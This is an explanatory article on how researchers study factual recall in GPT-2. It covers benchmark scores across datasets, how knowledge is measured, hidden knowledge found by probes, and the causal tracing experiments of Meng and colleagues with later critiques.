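# Studying factual recall in GPT-2, a model that knows few facts

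## What is factual recall, and why was it studied in GPT-2?

In research on language models, factual recall means producing the missing part of a fact from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model that recalls the fact continues with "Seattle". The city's name isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights. Researchers also study tasks in the same models where the answer is in the prompt. One is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model can copy the right answer, "Mary", from the prompt.

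Researchers write a fact as a tuple (s, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the object is the expected answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records in this form, by putting names into templates. For example, "LeBron James" fills the blank in "___ plays the sport of".

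The format suits facts with one short answer. Much of what people would call knowledge does not fit it, and Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Because a language model predicts one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, scoring may also cover only the first token of the answer. For example, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, treat "Wash" as the answer when the full answer is "Washington".

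### From the prompt to the next token

GPT-2 is a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of near-identical layers. It is also autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer names break into several. For example, the name of the runner Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea".

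The model first turns every token of "The Space Needle is in downtown" into a vector, called an embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sentence. In the largest GPT-2 each vector is a list of 1,600 numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. There is one such stream for "downtown", another for "is", and so on. At any one position, layer l changes the stream like this:

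h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l−1) is the previous layer's output, and h(0) is the embedding plus its position vector. The attention layer's output, a(l), is the sum of the outputs of its attention heads. A head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors from that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average a set of "value" vectors. A mask sets the weight on every later position to zero.

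The term m(l) is the output of the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes one position at a time:

m(l) = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( a(l) + h(l−1) ) )

The function γ rescales the incoming vector, and the matrix W_fc maps it to a longer list of numbers. A simple nonlinear function, σ, then transforms each number on that list, and W_proj maps the result back to the width of the stream.

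At the position of "downtown", the stream initially contains only the word "downtown" and its place in the sentence. The MLP layers at that position have no direct access to "Needle", so any information about the subject that affects the final prediction must arrive through attention, the only part of the network that passes information between positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If recall has worked, "Seattle" gets a high probability.

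The architecture allows this to happen in more than one way. The layers at "Needle" could look up the city, and attention could then carry "Seattle" to "downtown". Or attention could carry only the identity of the building, and the lookup could then happen at the last position. Geva and colleagues note more generally that the model has to merge the subject and relation, and that it could do so at different layers and positions.

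The layer equation also explains why these models are well suited to experiments. In a 48-layer model, the final vector is the sum of the embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. A researcher can delete one of these terms, or replace it with its value from a different run, and measure how the probability of "Seattle" changes. But each layer computes its output from the sum so far, so deleting an early term also changes the later ones.

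### The GPT-2 family

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company withheld the full version for fear of malicious use, then published the weights in stages, smallest first. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the last release, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that researchers call GPT-2 XL.

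| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of residual stream | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | February 2019 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | May 2019 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | August 2019 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | November 2019 |

Some papers give the sizes of the two smallest models as 117 million and 345 million parameters. These figures come from the original report, and OpenAI later attributed them to a counting error. The original report and Geva and colleagues use "GPT-2" to mean only the largest model, while much other work uses it for the whole family.

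Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a dataset called WebText, which they describe in the original report, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They collected pages linked from Reddit, keeping only links with at least three "karma", a rough sign that other users had found them worthwhile. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, with no links from after December 2017. They also removed every Wikipedia document, because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia and they did not want test material in the training data.

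Excluding Wikipedia from WebText, GPT-2's training data, was a sensible precaution in 2019, but it complicates the study of facts. The subjects, relations and objects in CounterFact all come from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, so researchers have been testing GPT-2 on the contents of an encyclopedia that OpenAI had removed from its training text. Some of that content probably remained, since other websites repeat what Wikipedia says and sometimes copy it. Radford and colleagues found that 2.42% of the eight-word sequences in the test portion of WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, also occurred in WebText, though many were common phrases. Still, when GPT-2 gets a CounterFact prompt wrong, the cause may be that the fact rarely appeared in training, and not only that the model is small. Similarly, if a later model trained on Wikipedia does better,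 its size may not be the only reason.

### Why researchers chose these models

The reason Meng and colleagues give for studying autoregressive models is that earlier research on stored knowledge had mostly looked at masked models such as BERT, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. How autoregressive models store knowledge was, in their words, "under-explored". This reason applies to GPT-like models in general, and they also ran some of their experiments on two larger open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), so the preference for GPT-2 XL looks mostly practical.

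The first reason for studying GPT-2 is that its weights are open. Researchers have to read and overwrite the vectors inside the network to run these experiments, which they can't do through an interface that returns only text. OpenAI's stated purpose in releasing the largest model was to help detect machine-written text. It did not have interpretability particularly in mind, though it described its code repository as a starting point for researchers who want to experiment.

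Studying a small model also takes less compute. Causal tracing, the main method of Meng and colleagues, adds noise to the subject's embeddings, restores one internal state, and measures how far the answer's probability recovers. They used ten samples of noise for each of 1,000 prompts. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 states to restore, which makes 4,800 runs, so a thousand such prompts would need nearly five million. That is feasible with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but a much larger one would require far more compute. Their editing method, ROME, takes about two seconds per fact on a single graphics card.

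GPT-2's layers are also simple, because attention runs first and the MLP then works on the result. GPT-J runs the two in parallel, so an MLP does not receive the attention output of its own layer, and findings about what each part does may not carry over exactly.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) are unusually open about such motives in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They studied GPT-2 small's failures at indirect object identification, and chose a small model so that they could run the whole experiment on a laptop and inspect every prompt by hand. Processing 300 prompts took about ten minutes. They could also use an existing software library for reading a model's internal states and a published set of sparse autoencoders (networks that split those states into features a person can label), and compare their results with the earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues.

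Because GPT-2 takes little compute to run, they could do a check that changed their conclusion. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object changing hands in the prompt was "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3% of those prompts. To test whether the wrong sense of "keys" was causing the failures, they removed the feature from the residual stream. Accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was associated with failure but wasn't enough to explain it.

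Resources like these make GPT-2 the easy choice for the next study. For example, Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact and selected them using Meng and colleagues' procedure. This makes the results easier to compare, but any fault in the selection carries over from one paper to the next.

### Knowing, storing and retrieving

People often conflate three questions about factual recall: whether a model has learned a fact, where it stores the fact, and how it retrieves it.

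Whether a model counts as knowing a fact depends on how its output is tested. Test results can differ even on a simple task. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model to produce the right name, it did so on 79.7% of their prompts, which also differed from those of Wang and colleagues. Meng and colleagues count a fact as known if GPT-2 XL, freely continuing a template, names the correct object before any other capitalized word. This kind of test cannot distinguish memory from a good guess. A model with nothing in its weights about a person may correctly place them in Rome because their name sounds Italian.

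Geva and colleagues explicitly distinguish their question, how a model extracts facts, from that of previous work, which they describe as asking where facts are stored. Facts are stored in the weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt, so studying how the model retrieves them means looking at its activations, the vectors that exist only while it processes a particular prompt.

Meng and colleagues found that, before the final layers, the activations with the largest effect were at the last token of the subject's name, where middle MLP layers contributed most. They proposed that those layers store the facts. Because this was a hypothesis about weights based on evidence about activations, they then tested it by editing weights. An activation at "Needle" might matter because the layers below have just written "Seattle" into it, or only because it carries the building's identity to a later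 lookup.

Both of these questions apply only if the model knows the fact, so GPT-2 is poorly suited to studying them. Radford and colleagues report that the largest version answered 4.1% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, repeats OpenAI's warning that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". Meng and colleagues mention their "observations of guessing behavior" when they advise against relying on such models for facts.

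Wang and colleagues could study a skill that their model clearly had, but GPT-2 knows few facts. Anyone who studies its factual recall has to select the prompts it answers correctly, and some of those answers will be guesses. Averaging over these prompts mixes guesses with recalled facts in unknown proportion. If guessing and recall depend on different parts of the network, an attempt to find where GPT-2 stores facts may partly identify the parts it uses to guess.

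## How many facts does GPT-2 know?

GPT-2 XL scores from 4% to 78% on published tests of factual knowledge, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the tests require. It scores lowest on a test where it has to produce the answer itself, and highest on one where it only has to rank the true answer above a single false one.

### What each dataset counts as success

LAMA (2019) set the pattern for this kind of test. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) describes its method and its faults. LAMA takes a fact from Wikidata, such as (France, has capital, Paris), writes it as a sentence, and hides the object. The model succeeds if it ranks the hidden word first in its whole vocabulary. The part of LAMA that most researchers use has 31,479 facts in 41 relations.

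A model can get some of these facts right without having learned them. In the relation that places a location on its continent, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica", because a random draw from Wikidata includes many small islands there. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would therefore score 72%. LAMA can also mark true answers wrong. If the expected answer for a country that borders Germany is "Poland", then "Denmark" counts as an error. LAMA can only use answers that are a single token, which rules out most long or rare names.

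LAMA was also designed for masked models like BERT, so researchers who study GPT-2 reuse LAMA's facts in prompts where the object comes last. Many of these prompts come from ParaRel, a 2021 dataset with several handwritten templates for each relation, such as "[X] was born in" and "[X] is originally from". ParaRel was designed to measure consistency, or whether a model gives the same answer however the prompt is worded. This is separate from accuracy, since a model that names the same wrong city every time is perfectly consistent.

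zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset from 2017 that researchers later adopted for testing model editing. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of its records, each with a factual statement, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. The model succeeds if it gives the expected answer a higher probability than any other. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL succeeded on 22.2% of the statements, 21.3% of the paraphrases and 24.2% of the unrelated facts.

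CounterFact's 21,919 records come from ParaRel, but Meng and colleagues score them differently. Each record pairs the true object with a false one and includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about "neighboring" subjects that share the true object. For the Eiffel Tower, whose true object is Paris, one neighbor might be the Louvre. With Rome as the false object, the model passes if it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome" when the prompt is about the Louvre. Unedited GPT-2 XL passes 78.1% of the time.

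The 78.1% measures how often GPT-2 gives the true object a higher probability than a false one, which is different from how often it recalls the fact. Random guessing would score 50%, and the model can succeed while giving both objects a tiny probability and preferring a third word. On average, the true object's probability is only 5 percentage points higher than the false one's. CounterFact has about 60 objects per relation, so a true object that is more probable than 78.1% of the other 59 still ranks below about 13 of them. The comparison suits the dataset's purpose, which is to detect whether an edit to one subject has also affected others, but it is weak evidence of how many facts the model could produce unaided.

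The number of correct completions is a better measure of how many facts GPT-2 knows. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) report in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 CounterFact facts correctly. If those facts came from a search of every record, GPT-2 XL completes 5.5% of the dataset correctly.

### How GPT-2 scores

GPT-2 XL's lowest score is the 4.1% on Natural Questions. Radford and colleagues put example questions and answers in the prompt to show that answers should be short, and they accepted only exact matches. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than the 1.0% scored by a baseline that gives the most common answer for each type of question ("who", "where" and so on). Systems that look up the answer in documents scored between 30% and 50% at the time. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right, though he claimed 17 by counting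 three he felt he should have known.

The questions are hard, but GPT-2 XL does much better on the few where it is confident. When the questions are ranked by the probability it gave its own answer, it got 63.1% of the top 1% right. Of its 30 most confident answers, 22 were correct, including Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*. Its wrong answers are often of the right type. For example, it named California as the largest US state by area, and Peter Dinklage as the actor who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones*.

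BEAR, which Wiland and colleagues built to replace LAMA, is the most useful test for comparing models. To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, they write one sentence per candidate answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in each. The model succeeds if the true sentence has the highest total. This method allows answers of any length and works for both masked and autoregressive models. The dataset has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, usually with a little over 20 candidates per relation. Within a relation, every answer is equally common, and Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names give the answer away, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its manufacturer. They averaged the results over three wordings.

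| Model | Natural Questions | zsRE statements | CounterFact neighbors (chance: 50%) | BEAR (chance: 4.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.0% or less | – | – | 13.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | – | 18.8% | 74.9% | 19.0% |
| GPT-2 large | – | 20.6% | 75.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.1% | 22.2% | 78.1% | 26.2% |

Figures can be compared fairly only within a column. For example, 22.2% is GPT-2 XL's accuracy on zsRE, GPT-2 large's score on BEAR, and the share of CounterFact's main prompts on which unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the false object. On that last measure, a lower number is better.

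GPT-2 XL scores well above chance on BEAR but well below newer models. Gemma 2B, a 2024 model listed at 2 billion parameters, gets 51.5%. Llama 2 13B has the highest score of the 22 models, 66.9%. The newest models tested date from early 2024, so these results don't measure how far GPT-2 XL is behind models from 2025 or 2026.

Scores from a newer test can't fill the gap, because they depend too much on the questions asked. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. When the models gave their single most likely continuation, they were right 21.2% of the time on average. That is slightly below GPT-2 XL's score on zsRE, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL knows as much as these models, which all come from the same families as models that scored above 60% on BEAR.

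### One fact under several measures

Different measures can also give different results for a single fact. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model knows that the author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, using six wordings of the question. The rankings below are invented to show how the measures work.

| Prompt | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren was born in | Denmark | Sweden | Norway |
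| Astrid Lindgren is originally from | Sweden | Norway | Finland |
| Astrid Lindgren was originally from | Norway | Sweden | Denmark |
| Astrid Lindgren originated from | Germany | Norway | Sweden |
| Astrid Lindgren is native to | Denmark | Sweden | Norway |
| Astrid Lindgren originates from | Sweden | Denmark | Germany |

A top-1 test counts the fact as unknown with the first prompt, because the model's first choice is Denmark, but as known with the second. A pairwise test of Sweden against another country, such as Japan, counts it as known with all six prompts. Consistency can be measured by checking how often two prompts give the same first choice. This happens in 2 of the 15 pairs of prompts, so the model is very inconsistent.

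Saynova and colleagues use a more lenient rule, which counts a model as confident in an answer if the answer is among its top three for at least five paraphrases. Sweden is in the top three for all six paraphrases and Norway for five, so the model would count as confident in both, though only Sweden is correct. This is partly why Saynova and colleagues also require an answer to be correct, among other conditions, before they treat it as recalled. In this example, the model may have learned only that Lindgren's name sounds Scandinavian.

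Top-1 accuracy is closest to what a user sees, but a small change in wording can flip the result. In an extreme case, Wiland and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when they replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with a sentence about where X has its governmental seat. The Llama 2 models showed no such drop. Top-3 accuracy is less sensitive to wording, but it also counts answers that the model ranks only second or third.

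### Why the scores are low

One possible reason GPT-2 knows few facts is that it is too small. All four GPT-2 models trained on the same text, so the differences between them are good evidence that size matters. The largest has more than twelve times as many parameters as the smallest and roughly twice the BEAR score. Radford and colleagues likewise took the improvement with size on Natural Questions as a sign that limited capacity had been a major reason neural networks did poorly on such tasks.

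How much a parameter can store is uncertain, so any estimate of GPT-2's capacity is rough. If each parameter stores two bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice, the 1.558 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL would hold about 3.1 billion bits, or 390 megabytes. The two-bit figure is an assumption that nobody derived from GPT-2's test scores. At one bit per parameter, the model would hold 195 megabytes, and at four bits, 780 megabytes.

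By this estimate, CounterFact would fit easily. Picking one of its 749 objects takes about 9.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 749), and recording which subject and relation it belongs to takes more. Even at a generous 100 bits per fact, the 21,919 records need 2.2 million bits, less than a thousandth of the estimated capacity.

But the same parameters also have to store grammar, style and everything else that helps predict 40 gigabytes of web pages, and training doesn't single out the facts that researchers will later test. On a standard sample of Wikipedia text, GPT-2 XL's predictions leave 0.93 bits of uncertainty per byte. If its training text is similar, those 40 gigabytes contain about 37 billion bits of information that the model can't predict, roughly twelve times its assumed capacity. It could not have memorized most of that information, so the facts it knows depend partly on which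 details training favors.

GPT-2 XL probably did not use its full capacity either. Radford and colleagues report that all four models underfit their training data. The models predicted new pages about as well as pages from the training data, and they were still improving when training stopped.

Models of about the same size as GPT-2 XL but with different training can also score higher than its 26.2% on BEAR. OPT-1.3B, released in 2022, has fewer parameters but scores 31.5%. Gemma 2B has slightly more parameters and scores almost twice as high as GPT-2 XL. These models differ from GPT-2 in several ways at once, so BEAR scores can't separate the effects of more text, better text and longer training.

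Another part of the explanation is that GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, though nobody has measured how much this matters. Wiland and colleagues found that models' scores differed less on BEAR than on LAMA's facts for the same relations. They suggest that LAMA favors models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT. They reduced this advantage in BEAR by favoring well-known subjects that other websites are likely to mention, but BEAR's facts still come from Wikidata.

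Finally, many of the facts are rare. Saynova and colleagues draw on earlier work which found that models are less likely to know facts that seldom occur in their training data. Since counting occurrences is laborious, they use the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page instead. This is a rough measure of rarity for GPT-2, because OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from its training data. Rarity can't explain everything, however. Wiland and colleagues excluded subjects and objects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views over about seven years, and GPT-2 XL still chose the wrong answer for almost three quarters of the remaining facts.

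### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

So far, a wrong answer has counted as a sign that the model doesn't know the fact. It might instead have stored the fact and failed to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues tested for this with a stricter version of the pairwise comparison in CounterFact. In place of one false object, they compare every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one:

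K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 means that the model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score uses the model's hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe for this, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether the answer is correct. If the probe gives a higher K than every external score they tried, they take this as evidence of hidden knowledge.

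They asked about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The probe did better for all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Generation probability ranked only 3 of 8 pairs correctly for this question, while the probe ranked all 8 correctly. In 9% of questions, the probe put the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

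Even if a probe finds the right answer, the model may not be able to use it. The probe is trained on labeled examples, and it might learn to detect signs of uncertainty instead of the fact. Gekhman and colleagues reply that it is harder to rank many answers to the same question using such signs than to judge separate statements. This is reasonable but doesn't rule out the possibility.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) challenges claims of hidden knowledge more directly. It traces the correct verdict from the hidden states to the answer in five models from three families. The verdict is lost at the last step, which suggests that the fault lies in how the model converts its knowledge into an answer, and that the knowledge was not hidden deep in the network. Choosing a verdict is a different task from producing a name, though, so this explanation may not cover cases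 like the Volvo.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, don't use probes. They test whether a model encodes a fact by giving it a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the object, or the same passage followed by a question. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task. It counts as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage, two about the object and two about the subject.

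GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the 2,150 facts by this measure, but fail to recall 25–33% of the facts unless they can reason before answering. Reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that models encode but can't recall directly. The strongest models encode rare facts only slightly less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeds 25 percentage points. The definitions explain part of the difference between encoding and knowing, since passing one of two tasks is easier than passing four of four. They don't explain all of it, because the four questions include reversed ones, where the models could often recognize the right answer in a list but not produce it.

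Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-2. Their results show that a model can store a fact and still answer wrongly, but they don't show how often this happens in GPT-2 XL. It may be less common there, because Calderon and colleagues found that larger models mainly encode more facts and do not necessarily recall them better. A small model's wrong answers are therefore more likely to involve facts it never stored. Studies that select prompts by correct answers leave out any facts that GPT-2 XL stores but can't state.

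The completion task from Calderon and colleagues would be easy to run on GPT-2, which was trained only to continue text, but the result would be hard to interpret. The task works by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in a model's training data, and for GPT-2 that context was almost never a Wikipedia article.

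## What does causal tracing find in GPT-2 XL?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which internal states matter for an answer. The method is based on causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure. In causal tracing, the cause is the subject's name, the effect is the probability of the answer, and every internal state is a possible intermediate step.

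In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing points mainly to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. How sharp this pattern looks depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt and how many layers they restore at once.

### The three runs

Each trace compares three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the hidden state (the residual stream) at every token after every layer. P[o] is the probability the model assigns to the correct object in this run.

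In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, but the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls to P*[o].

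The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one chosen token and layer, the researchers replace the hidden state h with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. The object's probability in this run is P*,h[o].

Two differences summarize the result:

Total effect: TE = P[o] − P*[o]

Indirect effect of h: IE(h) = P*,h[o] − P*[o]

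The total effect is how much probability the noise removes, and the indirect effect is how much of it returns when the researchers restore h. Averaging each over many prompts gives the average total effect (ATE) and average indirect effect (AIE), both in percentage points.

Over the 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues traced, GPT-2 XL gives the correct object an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report the difference, called the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points (the rounded averages give 18.5). If restoring a state raises the average from 8.47% to about 17.2%, that state has an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect.

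Indirect effects of different states can't be added together. The state at "Needle" after layer 15 is the state after layer 14 plus two more terms, so restoring either state brings back much of the same information.

### Which facts counted as known

Meng and colleagues wanted to trace only facts that GPT-2 XL knew. They filled CounterFact's templates with its subjects and had the model continue each one by greedy generation, always adding the most probable next token. They kept a text if it named the correct object before any other capitalized word. They drew the 1,000 tracing prompts at random from these texts. Each prompt was the text up to the object, including any words the model had added.

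Suppose a template gives "The Space Needle is located in" and the model continues with "the heart of downtown Seattle". The first capitalized word is "Seattle", so the fact counts as known, and the prompt becomes "The Space Needle is located in the heart of downtown". If the continuation had been "Tacoma, near Seattle", the fact would not have counted.

Because generation was greedy, the object's first token was always the model's top choice after the prompt, but its probability averaged only 27.0%. The rule also doesn't require the model to give the same answer when the question is reworded. Read literally, it allows some wrong answers, because it only checks capitalized words. If the correct instrument is the piano and the model writes "guitar and piano", the fact passes and its prompt ends in "guitar and".

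### Where restoring a state helps

Restoring a state has a large effect in two places. Meng and colleagues call the first the late site, which is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. Its effect is unsurprising, since restoring the final vector at that position always brings back the full original probability. The second is the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which Meng and colleagues describe as a new discovery.

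The largest average effect of restoring a single state at the early site is 8.7 points, at layer 15. Layer numbers start at 0, so this is the sixteenth of 48 layers. An appendix gives 15.0% as the object's probability after restoring this state, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The same appendix also gives 15.0% for restoring MLP outputs, which matches the main text, so the 15.0% for the single state may be a copying error. The main text's 8.7 points is the safer figure.

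To find out which type of layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs, m(l), or only the attention outputs, a(l), instead of the whole hidden state. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. A result "at layer 17" therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

| What they restored | Token | Layers | Object's probability | Gain in points |
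|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (corrupted run) | – | – | 8.47% | – |
| One hidden state | Last of subject | 15 | about 17.2% | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last of subject | 13–22 | 15.0% | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of subject | – | about 10.1% | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of prompt | 28–37 | 16.5% | about 8.0 |
| Everything (clean run) | – | – | 27.0% | 18.6 |

At the last token of the subject, restoring ten MLP outputs recovers about four times as much probability as restoring ten attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention matters more, which is consistent with attention bringing in information from the subject there.

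One hidden state can have a larger effect than ten MLP outputs because it is the sum of everything added up to that layer, so we can't tell from the 8.7 points what happened at layer 15 itself. In the lowest layers, the stream at "Needle" contains little more than the word "Needle", and restoring it does not bring back "Space". By the middle layers, attention has had enough layers to gather the whole name at that position, and the peak may only reflect this gathering.

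### The severing test

To test whether the MLPs do more than pass the name along, Meng and colleagues changed the restored run. They chose a token, usually the last of the subject, and fixed every MLP output there to its value from the corrupted run. They then restored a hidden state at that token as before. The restored state could still affect the answer through attention and the residual stream, but no longer through the later MLP layers at that token.

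If a restored state already contains what the rest of the model needs, freezing the MLPs should make little difference. Meng and colleagues found this for states in the higher layers. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they had depended on MLP layers above them. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such change between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that MLP layers in the middle of the network are essential for recalling a fact.

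One weakness is that freezing the MLPs also adds corrupted outputs to the residual stream. If a researcher restores the state after layer 5, the model still adds 42 corrupted MLP outputs to it, compared with 17 after layer 30. Restoring a state at a lower layer would therefore lose more of its effect even if the MLPs were not looking anything up. Freezing attention adds just as many corrupted outputs without producing the same pattern, which is evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, since a corrupted MLP output may do more damage than a corrupted attention output.

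The test also can't identify what the MLPs add, which might be the city or only a fuller description of the building.

### The hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the model recalls a fact in its middle-layer MLPs when it processes the subject's last token. In their account, each of these MLPs receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs memorized properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the prompt's last token.

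When the model processes "Needle" in a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", it can't use the relation, because a mask hides all later tokens. If the MLPs retrieve the city at that point, they must do so regardless of which relation follows. This is why, under the hypothesis, the model would retrieve several properties of the Space Needle, and the later words would determine which one it uses.

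Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. They based this on earlier work which found that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect on its behavior. This part of the hypothesis goes well beyond the traces, which show where restoring activations helps on average, not whether the layers are interchangeable.

### Traces that do not fit

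Individual traces vary, and Meng and colleagues show several that do not follow the average pattern. In a typical trace, for NTFS, a file system developed by Microsoft, the MLP layers at the last letter of the name are decisive. For "Windows Media Player", also from Microsoft, the decisive token is "Windows", and the last words of the name matter little. To place the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the model depends on "Mitsubishi" and not on "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it depends mainly on the title "Madame".

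Some of these exceptions are easy to explain. "Windows" and "Mitsubishi" identify the company, so the model doesn't need the rest of the name. "Madame" doesn't identify a particular person, but it suggests that she was French, which would be enough for a reasonable guess at where she died.

In another trace, the model gives "piano" as a musician's instrument with low confidence. No run of MLP layers within the musician's name is decisive. The model seems to guess "piano" from the word "performing", which is in the prompt but outside the name. The selection rule still counted this prediction as a known fact.

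A guess of this kind should be recognizable in the trace. The noise affects only the subject, so "performing" stays intact in the corrupted run and "piano" should lose little of its probability. A guess based on the name is harder to detect. If the model infers a birthplace from an Italian surname, noise on the surname removes the cue and the probability falls. Restoring a state at the end of the name can bring the cue back, so the trace may look much like one of recall, and tracing alone can't distinguish the two. Saynova and colleagues later repeated the analysis with the answers sorted by type.

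### Noise or another subject

Critics of causal tracing usually object to the random noise it adds to embeddings. GPT-2 XL was not trained on noisy embeddings, so its layers may behave in ways they never would on real text. Restoring a state might then help because it repairs this disruption rather than because the state contains the fact.

The alternative is to replace the subject with another real one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in each pair have the same relation and number of tokens but different answers. One pair is about the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple, and another is about the sports of Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football). They ran the model on the Kinkakuji prompt as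 the corrupted version of the Eiffel Tower prompt, then restored states from the Eiffel Tower run. They also repeated this with the two prompts' roles swapped, for every pair.

Zhang and Nanda report in their main text that GPT-2 XL has an average accuracy of 49.0% on these prompts. They clarify in their appendix that this is the average probability of the correct token, which was much lower in the original sample, at 27.0%.

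Adding noise and then restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to the original result. With swapped subjects, the peak no longer stood out. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. The contrast also appeared in GPT-2 large. Since both methods used the same prompts, the difference can't be due to the choice of facts.

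One possible reason is that swapping removes less information than adding noise. The Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are both famous landmarks, so restoring a state that only encodes "famous landmark" would change nothing in the swapped run. Noise can erase that general information along with the particular building, so part of the original peak might come from MLP layers that compute what kind of thing the subject is. The swapped prompt also gives the model a specific competing answer, "Kyoto", which the restored state has to outweigh.

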